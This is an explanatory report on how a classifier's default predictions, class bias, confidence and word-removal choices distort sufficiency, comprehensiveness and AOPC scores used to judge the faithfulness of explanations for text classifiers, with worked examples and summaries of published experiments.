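# How a model's baseline behaviour and class bias distort faithfulness scores for explanations

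## What sufficiency and comprehensiveness measure

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are two scores from explainable AI for judging explanations of a machine-learning model's predictions. To compute either score, researchers remove some words from a text, run the model again, and measure how much its output changes. They use the scores to compare explanation methods and, with less justification, to compare models.

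The models in question are mostly text classifiers, which sort texts into classes, such as positive and negative for film reviews, or attack and no attack for comments on Wikipedia. A classifier outputs a probability for each class, and the probabilities add up to one. The class with the highest probability is the prediction, so a model that gives 0.90 to "positive" and 0.10 to "negative" predicts "positive". The 0.90 measures the model's confidence but doesn't identify which words led to the prediction.

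Two forms of explanation matter here. A rationale is a subset of the input's tokens (words or pieces of words) offered as the basis of the prediction. The rest of the input is the rationale's complement. A feature attribution instead gives every token an importance score. LIME, a well-known attribution method, runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple model to the results. Other methods use gradients, or the attention weights with which a network combines its tokens. Keeping only the *k* tokens with the highest scores turns an attribution into a rationale. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the supporting words or sentences. It set *k* for each dataset to the average length of these human-marked rationales.

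### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can convince people and still be wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans, from faithfulness (called fidelity in some papers), which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge who sees a plausible explanation of a model's prediction about reoffending might take it for the model's actual reasoning. The same problem arises in lending, because a US lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for drawing those reasons from a black-box model.

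Asking people to rate explanations does not help measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the highlighted punctuation would make them distrust the wrong answers, yet the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached any answer. A person who could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

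In the ERASER results on film reviews, attention weights agreed better than LIME with the words that people had marked (0.417 against 0.280 on a measure of agreement). But when DeYoung and colleagues removed the top-scored words, the model's confidence fell by an average of 0.129 for attention and 0.187 for LIME. By that test, LIME identified more of what the model was using, even though it agreed less with people's choices.

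Removing words in this way is an erasure test. If the explanation is right about which tokens matter, deleting them should change the output, and deleting the others should not. This reasoning assumes that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Jacovi and Goldberg state this assumption without endorsing it.

### The two formulas

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness put numbers on the erasure test. The versions used as the standard here come from Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*:

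$$\text{Suff} = 1 - \max\big(0,\; p(\text{full}) - p(\text{rationale only})\big)$$

$$\text{Comp} = \max\big(0,\; p(\text{full}) - p(\text{complement only})\big)$$

Every *p* is the probability of the class that the model predicts on the full input, even if the model predicts a different class once some words are removed. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. A rationale has high sufficiency when this probability stays about the same with only the rationale as input, and high comprehensiveness when the probability drops sharply with the rationale removed.

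Take the sentence "The film was slow but utterly charming", and suppose that a model gives it a probability of 0.90 for "positive". (All the probabilities in this example are invented.) The proposed rationale is the single word "charming". Shown only that word, the model gives "positive" 0.82, so sufficiency is 1 − (0.90 − 0.82) = 0.92. Shown "The film was slow but utterly", it gives 0.30, so comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. Two other rationales for the same prediction come out like this:

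| Rationale | p(rationale only) | p(complement only) | Suff | Comp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| charming | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| utterly charming | 0.96 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| The film was | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.01 |

In the second row, the model is more confident with the rationale alone than with the whole sentence, because the rationale leaves out "slow", which lowers its confidence. The difference is −0.06, which the max in the formula turns into zero. In the third row, the model predicts "positive" with a confidence of 0.65 from three words that express no opinion, because this invented model is slightly biased towards "positive" when the input contains no evidence.

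The two scores can also disagree, which is why both are used. Carton and colleagues describe an abusive Wikipedia comment that contained two personal attacks, only one of which annotators had marked. The marked words alone were enough for the model's prediction (sufficiency 1.0), but removing them had little effect because the other attack remained (comprehensiveness 0.001). A sentence pair from a logical inference dataset showed the reverse. One sentence described a man sitting on a couch and the other described him lying down, and annotators marked "sits" and "laying" as the contradiction. Removing these words removed almost all support for the model's prediction (comprehensiveness 0.999), but the words alone provided almost none (sufficiency 0.002). Carton and colleagues count the second case as a failure of the metric, because the words do establish the contradiction but the model had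 not learned the rule that makes them sufficient.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that the disagreement can reverse a ranking. They construct a model with four yes-or-no features and compare two rationales for the same output. With the scores rescaled to probabilities, keeping only the first rationale lowers the model's score by 0.65, and removing it lowers the score by 0.75. For the second rationale, the drops are 0.70 and 0.95. The first rationale is more sufficient and the second is more comprehensive, and neither formula is enough to determine which is more faithful.

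### Signs and conventions

ERASER, which made the pair of metrics popular, defined both as plain drops in probability:

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(\text{full}) - p(\text{rationale only})$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(\text{full}) - p(\text{complement only})$$

Here a *low* sufficiency is good, because it means that the model lost little confidence when it saw only the rationale. Both scores can be negative, and several in the ERASER results are. On one question-answering dataset, for example, LIME's sufficiency was −0.154. A negative comprehensiveness means that the model grew more confident in its prediction when the rationale was removed, which DeYoung and colleagues call counterintuitive. Carton and colleagues reversed the direction of sufficiency and clipped negative values at zero, partly to keep both scores between 0 and 1. They report that the clipping makes little practical difference.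 Because of the reversal, however, a sufficiency of 0.08 is excellent under ERASER's definition but very poor under Carton and colleagues' definition.

A third form ignores the size of the change and looks only at whether the predicted class flips. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, scores comprehensiveness as 1 if the prediction changes when the rationale is gone, and sufficiency as 1 if the prediction stays the same when only the rationale is left. Sun then averages over rationales of different lengths and over the whole dataset. The word "charming" gets these scores under the three conventions:

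| Convention | Sufficiency | Better | Comprehensiveness | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeYoung and colleagues | 0.08 | lower | 0.60 | higher |
| Carton and colleagues | 0.92 | higher | 0.60 | higher |
| Sun | 1 | higher | 1 | higher |

The flip version is easy to interpret but coarse. It ignores a fall from 0.90 to 0.51 but gives full weight to one from 0.51 to 0.49. In the example, "The film was" would get a perfect sufficiency score of 1, because 0.55 is still "positive". A related measure is the fraction of top-ranked tokens one has to remove before the prediction flips. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), the explanations that score best on this measure may have the worst sufficiency.

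All of these conventions are still in use. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), on hate-speech detection, follows ERASER, treating lower sufficiency as better, and adds "soft" variants that disturb each token in proportion to its weight instead of removing it or keeping it whole. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), on cases before the European Court of Human Rights, uses the reversed and clipped form. From here on, higher sufficiency is better unless otherwise noted.

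### From one rationale to a whole ranking

A feature attribution ranks every token, and cutting it at one value of *k* throws most of the ranking away. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) avoids the choice by removing features one after another, most important first, and averaging the drop along the way:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\Big(p(\text{full}) - p(\text{full without the top } k)\Big)$$

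*L* is the number of removal steps. If a ranking puts the decisive features first, the probability drops sharply in the early steps, so the later terms are all large and the average is too. The measure was first used on images. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) replaced patches of 9 × 9 pixels with random values in the order given by a heatmap, stopped after 100 patches (about 16% of the picture), and averaged the result over 5,040 images.

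Suppose an attribution ranks "charming" first in the sample sentence, then "utterly", then "slow". Removing them cumulatively leaves probabilities of 0.30, 0.22 and, say, 0.50. The last is higher because "slow" had counted against "positive". The drops are 0.60, 0.68 and 0.40. Including the zero drop for the untouched sentence, AOPC is 1.68 / 4 = 0.42. A ranking that began with "The", "film" and "was" would score close to zero over the same three steps.

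Texts vary in length far more than images do, so DeYoung and colleagues replaced single steps with five cuts, at the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens, and averaged comprehensiveness and sufficiency over them. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) instead goes through the whole input one feature at a time and leaves out the zero term. Leaving it out would change the 0.42 above to 0.56. The paper defines comprehensiveness as the AOPC when the most important features are removed first, and sufficiency as the AOPC when the least important are removed first, so lower sufficiency is still better. This version of sufficiency serves the same purpose as the earlier ones, because removing tokens from the bottom of the ranking leaves a shorter and shorter rationale made of the top ones. In both orders the last step removes everything, so the final term compares the full input with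 an empty one, whatever the ranking.

### Ways of taking words out

Computing a prediction "without the top *k*" features requires choosing what to put in their place, because most models need a value for every feature, as Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) point out in *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods*. They found 26 explanation methods that work by removing features. These methods set features to zero or to a default value such as grey pixels, blur them, replace them with the output of a generative model, or average the prediction over many possible replacements. Some avoid the problem by training separate models for inputs with missing parts. Some conventions don't remove everything they should. Blurring a photograph, for instance, leaves large shapes such as mountains in place.

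With text, deletion is the obvious choice, since a sentence can simply get shorter. Carton and colleagues delete tokens and keep only the special markers that the model expects around its input. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) lists the alternatives:

- replacing a token's embedding (the vector that represents it inside the model) with zeros
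- putting a special mask token in its place
- averaging over the words that might have stood there
- choosing replacement words adversarially
- setting the model's attention to the token to zero

Edin and colleagues replace removed tokens with the mask token, or with the end-of-text token for GPT-2, which has no mask token. Different removal operators produce different inputs from the same rationale, and the model may well respond differently to each. A sufficiency score therefore means little unless the paper names the operator.

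### Whose score is it?

A paper that reports 0.60 for one explanation method and 0.40 for another treats the score as a property of the explanation, which is the assumption this report examines. Edin and colleagues argue that sufficiency and comprehensiveness "should only measure the feature attribution's faithfulness" but fall short of that ideal. DeYoung and colleagues, who introduced the metrics, noted that the scores depend on the underlying model and included results for random rankings as a reference. The 2015 image paper had already warned that a heatmap's quality depends on the classifier as well as on the method that produced it.

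Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight faithfulness criteria in a common notation, and in each one the only information about the model is its scores on the original input and on altered versions of it. Three of the eight are sufficiency, comprehensiveness and AOPC, in which the explanation only determines which tokens are kept and which are removed. The values subtracted, p(full), p(rationale only) and p(complement only), are all outputs of the model.

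## How a biased classifier makes an empty rationale look sufficient

One of the Wikipedia comments that Carton and colleagues studied reads "makes sense . have a good one". Their classifier correctly predicts "no attack". Annotators were instructed to highlight personal attacks, and this comment contains none, so its human rationale is empty. The empty rationale gets a sufficiency of 0.971, nearly the maximum, and a comprehensiveness of 0.0, the minimum.

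Both numbers follow from the formulas. Keeping only an empty rationale means deleting the whole comment, apart from the special markers. The classifier still has to divide its probability between the two classes, and it gives most of it to "no attack". A sufficiency of 0.971 means that

$$p(\text{full}) - p(\text{empty}) = 1 - 0.971 = 0.029$$

The probability of "no attack" fell by about three percentage points when the entire comment disappeared.

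An empty rationale has a comprehensiveness score of zero for every model and text. Its complement is the whole comment, so the formula subtracts p(full) from itself.

Carton and colleagues treat this case as a failure of the metric, not of the annotators. The classifier had learned a heavy bias towards "no attack" and predicts that class even for an empty input, so removing every word leaves a no-attack prediction unchanged. The bias also raises the sufficiency scores of short rationales. Highlighted words make up less than 5% of the average no-attack comment, compared with 35% of the average attack comment, yet sufficiency was higher in the no-attack class.

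### How the mix of comments moves the average

Some invented numbers make the effect easier to follow. Suppose that a classifier gives "no attack" 0.97 and "attack" 0.03 when the text is empty. For a certain harmless comment it gives "no attack" 0.99, and for a certain abusive comment it gives "attack" 0.95. An explanation method that highlights nothing, whatever the input, then gets these sufficiency scores:

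$$\text{harmless comment:}\quad 1 - (0.99 - 0.97) = 0.98$$

$$\text{attack:}\quad 1 - (0.95 - 0.03) = 0.08$$

The classifier and the explanation are the same in both cases. The scores differ by 0.90 because the formula uses the probability of the predicted class, and the classifier gives empty text a probability of 0.97 for one class and 0.03 for the other.

Papers usually report an average over a test set. Assume, for simplicity, that every harmless comment gets the same probabilities as the harmless one above, and every abusive comment the same as the abusive one. If 90% of the test set is harmless, the average sufficiency of the empty rationale is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.89. If half of it is harmless, the average is 0.53.

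The share of attacks in a dataset is partly a decision by the people who build it. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, collected the Wikipedia comments that Carton and colleagues later used. Only 0.9% of the 37,611 comments that they drew at random were attacks, which is too few for training a classifier. They therefore added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, and 16.9% of those were attacks. With the invented classifier, the method that highlights nothing would get these averages:

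| Test set | Share of attacks | Average sufficiency of the empty rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Random Wikipedia comments | 0.9% | 0.97 |
| Invented set, 90% harmless | 10% | 0.89 |
| All comments labelled by Wulczyn and colleagues | 11.7% | 0.87 |
| Comments by blocked users | 16.9% | 0.83 |
| Invented set, half harmless | 50% | 0.53 |

These averages also limit how far any real explanation can outscore the method that highlights nothing. A perfect method would score 1.00 on every comment, so its margin would be only 0.11 on the set that is 90% harmless and 0.47 on the balanced set.

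But balancing the test set does not remove the bias. Let *q* be the probability of "no attack" on empty text. The empty rationale has a sufficiency of 0.01 + *q* on the harmless comment and 1.05 − *q* on the attack, so the average is 0.53 for any *q* between 0.05 and 0.99. A classifier with no preference on empty text (*q* = 0.5) would have the same average, but it would score 0.51 and 0.55 on the two classes instead of the biased classifier's 0.98 and 0.08. On a balanced test set, researchers can see the bias only if they report each class separately.

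### Where the default comes from

In a logistic regression, anyone can read the default off the trained model. The model computes

$$p(\text{attack}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_i w_i x_i\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where *x* counts how often each word occurs, *w* is the weight of that word, and *b* is a constant called the intercept. With an empty text every count is zero, and only σ(*b*) remains. A default of 0.03 corresponds to an intercept of about −3.48. If words carried no information about attacks, training would push σ(*b*) towards the overall share of attacks, which is 11.7% in the Wikipedia data. But insults get large positive weights, and a text without insults is less likely than the average text to be an attack, so the intercept can end up well below that level.

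Some neural networks have an equally simple default. In *Extractive Adversarial Networks*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2018) trained a network on the Wikipedia comments to select a rationale and classify each comment from those words alone. With every word masked, its output depends only on the bias term of the last layer, the counterpart of the intercept. The usual random starting values put the default attack score near 0.5, but the researchers started the bias term at −2.94, for a default of 0.05. Accuracy stayed at 0.95, and the selected words matched the human highlights better (F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.49). In theory, training should find a good bias term by itself, but in these experiments the starting value had a lasting effect.

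Equally accurate networks can therefore have different defaults, which give the empty rationale different sufficiency scores. For example, if a network assigns a harmless comment a probability of 0.99 for "no attack", the empty rationale has a sufficiency of 0.96 when the network's default for that class is 0.95, but only 0.51 when the default is 0.5.

Ordinary text classifiers learn from complete texts, so their response to an empty one depends on how the network extrapolates. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's outputs tend to move towards the best constant prediction. This is the single answer that would minimise the average training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier with the standard cross-entropy loss, it is the share of each class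 in the training data. A network trained on all of the labelled Wikipedia comments would fall back to about 88% "no attack".

Kang and colleagues tested the idea by training networks on each of eight datasets and running them on shifted data, such as sketches in place of photographs or faces with added blur. To measure the size of the shift, they trained a separate model to tell the new data from the training data. The better this model separated the two, the closer the networks' outputs were to the best constant prediction.

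They also looked for a mechanism in networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. Unfamiliar inputs produced activations that lined up poorly with the learned weights, and these activations shrank in the later layers. The output then came mostly from the bias terms, which together gave roughly the best constant prediction. This resembles logistic regression, where an empty text leaves only the intercept.

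The evidence for text is limited, because only one of the eight datasets contained text (Amazon reviews), and for its shifted version the researchers kept only reviews that the network misclassified. None of the shifts involved deleting a whole input. Some image shifts moved outputs away from the constant. This happened with pictures that the researchers had altered to fool a digit classifier, and with speckled noise in photographs of faces, where a network that estimates age predicted higher ages as the noise increased. Kang and colleagues suggest that this network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. A text classifier might similarly treat shortness as evidence for a class if most very short comments in its training data belonged to that class.

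In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) expect a fallback to a constant in networks with many input dimensions, layers that keep activations in a limited range, and outputs that must add up to one. Networks without these properties, such as one that predicts an unbounded quantity from a few numbers, tend to give increasingly extreme answers. Classifiers such as RoBERTa, the pretrained language model that Carton and colleagues used for most of their analysis, have these properties. A fallback is therefore plausible for them, but the constant may not match the class shares.

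E-SNLI labels pairs of sentences as contradiction, entailment (the second sentence follows from the first) or neutral (neither of these). The classes are evenly balanced, so the best constant prediction is one third for each. If a model predicted this when given an empty rationale, that rationale would have a sufficiency of only 0.34 for any prediction made on the full text with a confidence of 0.99. Carton and colleagues report that their model instead learned a strong bias towards "neutral", possibly because "neutral" is the natural label when nothing connects the two sentences. Annotators highlighted only 16% of the words in neutral pairs, compared with nearly 40% in entailment pairs.

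### Defaults that change with the prompt

A large language model used as a classifier has a different default for each prompt. The user typically puts a few labelled examples in the prompt, adds the text to classify, and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the label words. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 one negative example ("Subpar acting") and one positive example ("Beautiful film"), followed by "N/A" in place of the review to classify. GPT-3 assigned "Positive" a probability of 61.8%.

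"Calibrate Before Use" identifies three biases behind such results. GPT-3 favours labels that are frequent in the prompt, labels that come near its end, and words that were common in its pretraining data. A label's position can outweigh its frequency. When the prompt contained three positive examples followed by a negative one, a small version of GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of a balanced set of reviews as negative.

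Editing the prompt can therefore change a sufficiency score even when the review, the rationale and the model's weights stay the same. Suppose that GPT-3 is 95% confident in its label for a review, and that its response to "N/A" is taken as the default. The empty rationale then has a sufficiency of 0.67 if the label is "Positive" and 0.43 if it is "Negative". Reordering the examples in the prompt would change both scores.

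Newer models have the same problem. *Beyond Performance* (Reif and Schwartz, 2024) tested ten language models on 279 tasks and measured their bias on ordinary inputs, partly by comparing accuracy across classes. For the Llama-2 models, the standard deviation of accuracy between classes was at least 0.6 times the average accuracy when the prompt contained two examples or fewer, and still about 0.4 times with eight. Larger and instruction-tuned models did better on this measure, but substantial bias remained.

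Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, varied the words that stood for the two classes, testing 20 pairs on five models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. With the pair "circle" and "square", all five models favoured "circle" before the prompt contained any examples, with average probabilities from 0.70 to 0.83. With four or more examples, the models answered "circle" more than 80% of the time in 170 of 172 test conditions, although the examples were balanced or nearly so.

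Guo and Yuan also removed the text to be classified, leaving only the slot for the answer, which is close to the empty input of a faithfulness test. In 28 of the 37 cases where a model gave mostly the same answer regardless of the text, it also preferred that answer when the text was removed. In other cases the preference was misleading. One model leaned towards "safe" (0.61) when the prompt had no examples, but answered "unsafe" to every text once the prompt had four or more.

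Zhao and colleagues proposed correcting the bias by rescaling the model's probabilities so that every label is equally likely for a content-free input such as "N/A". In Guo and Yuan's tests, this restored balance in only 16 of 45 biased conditions. Subtracting the model's average preference over a batch of real texts restored it in all 45, so the response to an empty input captured only part of the bias. Reif and Schwartz found that the content-free correction substantially worsened bias in instruction-tuned models.

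The correction also assumes that label probabilities should ideally be uniform when the input has no content, as *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) states explicitly. This is reasonable for classifying film reviews but much less so for detecting personal attacks, because an empty comment doesn't attack anyone.

### When absence is the evidence

A classifier is correct to label an empty comment "no attack", so one could object that the empty rationale for "makes sense . have a good one" may be the right explanation, and its score of 0.971 may be correct. If the classifier works by detecting insults, it predicts "no attack" because it detected none, and no word in the comment should be highlighted.

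Carton, Mei and Resnick had a similar idea when they designed their network to highlight little or nothing in harmless comments. They suggest that an explanation of "why" is really one of "why not", because it gives the information that separates an item from some alternative. Choosing a default means choosing that alternative, and for an abusive comment the obvious one is a harmless comment. They acknowledge that this does not work for beer reviews, because a review that contains no evidence has no natural rating.

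The objection therefore applies only to classes defined by the absence of something, and "positive" is not such a class for film reviews. If a sentiment classifier gave "positive" 0.97 on empty text, an empty rationale would score just as well as it does for harmless comments, but nobody could defend it on those grounds.

For classes that do fit the description, the objection is right about how models can work. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, trained a small network to sort images by whether they contain a green pixel. Red and blue pixels raise its output for "no green pixel", and green pixels lower it. A standard attribution method, applied to images without green, highlighted the red and blue pixels, which have nothing to do with the difference between the classes. It could not highlight green pixels because the images had none.

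Hesse and colleagues also built an example in which relying on the absence of a feature caused errors. They trained networks on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion, and no malignant one, appeared with a colourful patch. They used an existing technique to penalise the networks for treating the patch as evidence that a lesion was benign, but the networks still treated the lack of a patch as evidence that a lesion was malignant. The networks correctly classified 88% of malignant lesions without patches, but only 17% once the researchers added patches.

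So a model may well need no words to predict "no attack", but a high sufficiency score doesn't necessarily support the empty rationale. For example, one explanation method for the invented classifier might correctly find the insults that drive its "attack" predictions, and highlight nothing in harmless comments because there is nothing to find. Another might be broken and never highlight anything. On harmless comments, both get a sufficiency of 0.98 and a comprehensiveness of 0. Their scores differ only on attacks, where the broken method's sufficiency drops to 0.08. Attacks are so rare in the test set that the broken method's sufficiency still averaged 0.89.

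Comprehensiveness doesn't help here, because if the empty rationale is the correct explanation of a harmless comment, it receives the lowest possible score, and so does the broken explanation.

A classifier may also ignore its input altogether. If it gave "no attack" a probability of 0.97 for every text, the empty rationale would have a perfect sufficiency of 1.00. Highlighting nothing would also be correct here, but in this case because insults would not affect the classifier's output. Harmless comments contain no insults, so deleting words from them cannot show whether insults affect a classifier's output.

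Hesse and colleagues got around this problem in two ways. For the network that looks for green pixels, they computed the attribution for "no green pixel" on images that did contain green. The green pixel received a negative score, which exposed its role. For networks trained on ordinary photographs, they added content instead of removing it. They took the images that most strongly activated each unit in a network's last layers and pasted a small patch into a corner. In one network, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch, and 0.94 with patches chosen because they suppress the unit. One could test a comment classifier in a similar way by adding an insult to one copy of a harmless comment and a neutral phrase of the same length to another, then comparing how far the probability of "no attack" falls.

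A stricter definition of sufficiency would also rule out most empty rationales. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) describes a formal approach in which a set of features is sufficient for a prediction if the classifier assigns the same class to every input that shares those features. Every possible text shares the empty set, so an empty rationale would be sufficient only if the classifier gave all texts the same class, and a single detected attack is enough to refute that. Nobody can run a text classifier on every possible comment that contains a given rationale, so the sufficiency score uses only the original comment with everything outside the rationale deleted. When the rationale is empty, that leaves a blank comment, and the classifier's default determines the result.

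## How much scores change with the model, the class and the dataset

Most rationales are not empty, and Carton and colleagues measured how much the model matters for those too. They took human rationales from six datasets and scored the same rationales on four kinds of classifier:

| Dataset | Task | Average length in words | Share of words in the rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiAttack | Does a Wikipedia comment contain a personal attack? | 52 | 19% |
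| SST | Is a sentence from a film review positive or negative? | 19 | 35% |
| Movie | Is a whole film review positive or negative? | 774 | 11% |
| MultiRC | Is an answer to a question about a text true or false? | 322 | 23% |
| FEVER | Does a Wikipedia passage support or refute a claim? | 321 | 24% |
| E-SNLI | Do two sentences contradict each other, does one follow from the other, or neither? | 21 | 25% |

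Two of the classifiers were classic statistical models: logistic regression and random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The other two were neural networks: an LSTM, which processes a text one word at a time, and RoBERTa. All four date from 2020 or earlier, and this version of RoBERTa had only about 117 million parameters.

### The same rationales on different models

RoBERTa was the most accurate classifier on all six datasets, but on five of them the human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forest. Their comprehensiveness, however, ranged from 0.3 to 0.5 for RoBERTa and was much lower for the classic models. Although the explanations were the same for every model, a researcher would conclude that the classic models had the better ones if they went by sufficiency, and that RoBERTa did if they went by comprehensiveness.

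Differences in confidence may account for part of this. If a model gives its prediction a probability of *c* on the full text, deleting words can lower that probability by *c* at most, so

$$\text{Suff} \geq 1 - c, \qquad \text{Comp} \leq c$$

Carton and colleagues found that logistic regression often gave class probabilities of only 0.5 to 0.7 on SST. At a confidence of 0.6, sufficiency cannot fall below 0.4 and comprehensiveness cannot exceed 0.6. At a confidence of 0.99, the limits are 0.01 and 0.99.

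An adjustment called temperature scaling makes it possible to change a model's confidence and nothing else. It divides the raw class scores by a constant before the model turns them into probabilities, and engineers use it to correct overconfident networks. The classes keep their order, so every prediction stays the same. Dividing by 4 has this effect on an invented two-class model:

| | Original | Scores divided by 4 |
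|---|---|---|
| p(full) | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| p(rationale only) | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| p(complement only) | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Sufficiency | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.39 | 0.23 |

The less confident version has higher sufficiency and lower comprehensiveness, like the classic models in the experiment, even though it uses exactly the same evidence. (With other starting probabilities, sufficiency can fall as well.)

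Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2022), in *Calibrate to Interpret*, corrected the confidence of image classifiers with temperature scaling and a related method. They then deleted pixels in order of importance and tracked the probability of the predicted class. Because the uncorrected models started out more confident, they rescaled every curve to start at 1. Random deletion orders then gave similar curves before and after the correction. But the correction had changed the explanations, especially those from methods that use only the model's output, and some of the new explanations scored better. Confidence can therefore affect a score by changing both the size of the drops in probability and the features an explanation method selects.

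Some researchers measure drops in log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which gives more weight to changes near 0 and 1. A fall from 0.99 to 0.90 and a fall from 0.55 to 0.46 are both 0.09 in probability, but they are 2.40 and 0.36 in log-odds. The choice of scale can change the result of a comparison. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) compared two versions of the attribution method SHAP on four models. The version that works in log-odds did significantly better when the researchers measured drops in log-odds (p = 0.004), but not when they measured drops in probability (p = 0.606). Confidence still affects drops in log-odds, since dividing a model's raw scores by 4, which makes it less confident, also divides every difference in log-odds by 4.

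### Classes, datasets and training epochs

RoBERTa's scores also varied between classes of the same dataset. Sufficiency was fairly even across classes, with E-SNLI as the main exception, but comprehensiveness was not. The gap in comprehensiveness was largest in WikiAttack, where the rationales of harmless comments are mostly empty. Movie, MultiRC and FEVER also had large gaps, although their rationales cover similar shares of the text in each class.

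In FEVER, deleting the evidence affected "refutes" predictions more than "supports" predictions. Carton and colleagues offer two explanations. Evidence against a claim may be more distinctive, so nothing else in the passage can replace it, or RoBERTa may predict "supports" by default. For example, if a model gives "supports" a probability of 0.70 on empty text, deleting everything lowers a "supports" prediction from 0.95 to 0.70, but a "refutes" prediction from 0.95 to 0.30. Correcting for the empty-input prediction evened out the classes' scores in FEVER but not in Movie or MultiRC, so class bias probably explains only the gap in FEVER.

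Comparisons between datasets are also unreliable. For RoBERTa, the Movie dataset's rationales had the second-highest comprehensiveness of the six datasets. They should have had low comprehensiveness, because annotators did not have to mark all the evidence.

Sufficiency was about 0.85 for both MultiRC and SST, but giving RoBERTa only the rationales raised its accuracy on MultiRC and lowered it on SST. This can happen because sufficiency compares the model's prediction on the rationale with its prediction on the full text, even if the full-text prediction is wrong. If a rationale leaves out a misleading sentence and the model switches from the wrong class to the right one, accuracy goes up and sufficiency goes down.

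The scores can even differ between two points in one model's training. RoBERTa's accuracy settled after a single epoch (one pass through the training data), but sufficiency and comprehensiveness kept changing in later epochs, most visibly the sufficiency of the FEVER rationales. On MultiRC, comprehensiveness and accuracy peaked at different epochs. Carton and colleagues plotted these scores after correcting for the empty-input prediction, so changes in that prediction are unlikely to fully explain the differences. Most of the changes were modest, but they could reverse a close comparison between two explanation methods or two models.

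The corrected scores of logistic regression also changed with the strength of regularisation, a training setting that keeps a model's weights small. This happened even on MultiRC, where logistic regression never learned the task.

### What could cause a gap

Suppose that an explanation method scores higher on one model than on another. The models or the explanations could differ in at least five ways:

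- The models have different class biases, so one falls back to the predicted class when words disappear and the other does not.
- One model is more confident on full texts.
- The models use evidence differently. One may depend on a single word, while the other draws on several words that can replace each other.
- The models react differently to incomplete texts, whatever they do with complete ones.
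- The explanation describes one model less accurately than the other.

Only the last of these is a difference in faithfulness.

Carton and colleagues kept the rationales fixed, so an explanation method could not have chosen better words for one model than for another. This does not entirely rule out the last cause, because the same words can describe one model well and another badly. If one sentiment classifier relies on "charming" and another relies on the length of the review, the rationale "charming" is faithful only to the first. The corrected scores help to identify class bias, as in FEVER, but cannot separate the remaining causes.

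The formal definitions do not make scores comparable between models either. When Shanklin and colleagues rewrote existing criteria in a common notation, they required each new version to rank explanations of the same output exactly as the original did, but they allowed its scores to differ from the original's by a scale factor and an offset that depend on the model and the input. Two versions of a criterion can therefore produce the same rankings within each model but differ in which of two models gets the higher average score.

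### Higher scores from the same explanations

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, isolated one of the five causes by changing only how a model reacts to incomplete texts. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.)

Their experiment works because incomplete texts are easy to recognise. Each rationale consisted of the 10% of tokens with the highest scores, so it was a set of scattered fragments from a film review, and its complement was the same review with gaps. They trained a second network to recognise whether an input was a full text, a rationale or a complement and, for rationales and complements, which class it belonged to. This network was right 85% to 94% of the time on film reviews and at least 91% of the time on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about a passage.

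Hsia and colleagues then combined this detector with an ordinary classifier. Full texts went to the classifier, which handled them as before. For a rationale, the combined system reported complete confidence in the class, and for a complement it reported none. Comprehensiveness rose sharply:

| Explanation method | Film reviews, before | Film reviews, after | BoolQ, before | BoolQ, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
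| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The classifier's F1 score, a measure of how often its predictions are right, stayed at 92.4 on film reviews and 58.4 on BoolQ. The explanations of full texts stayed the same too. Even so, randomly highlighted words scored higher after the change than LIME had scored before it. (The figures for random words are identical in the two datasets, so one pair may be a copying error.)

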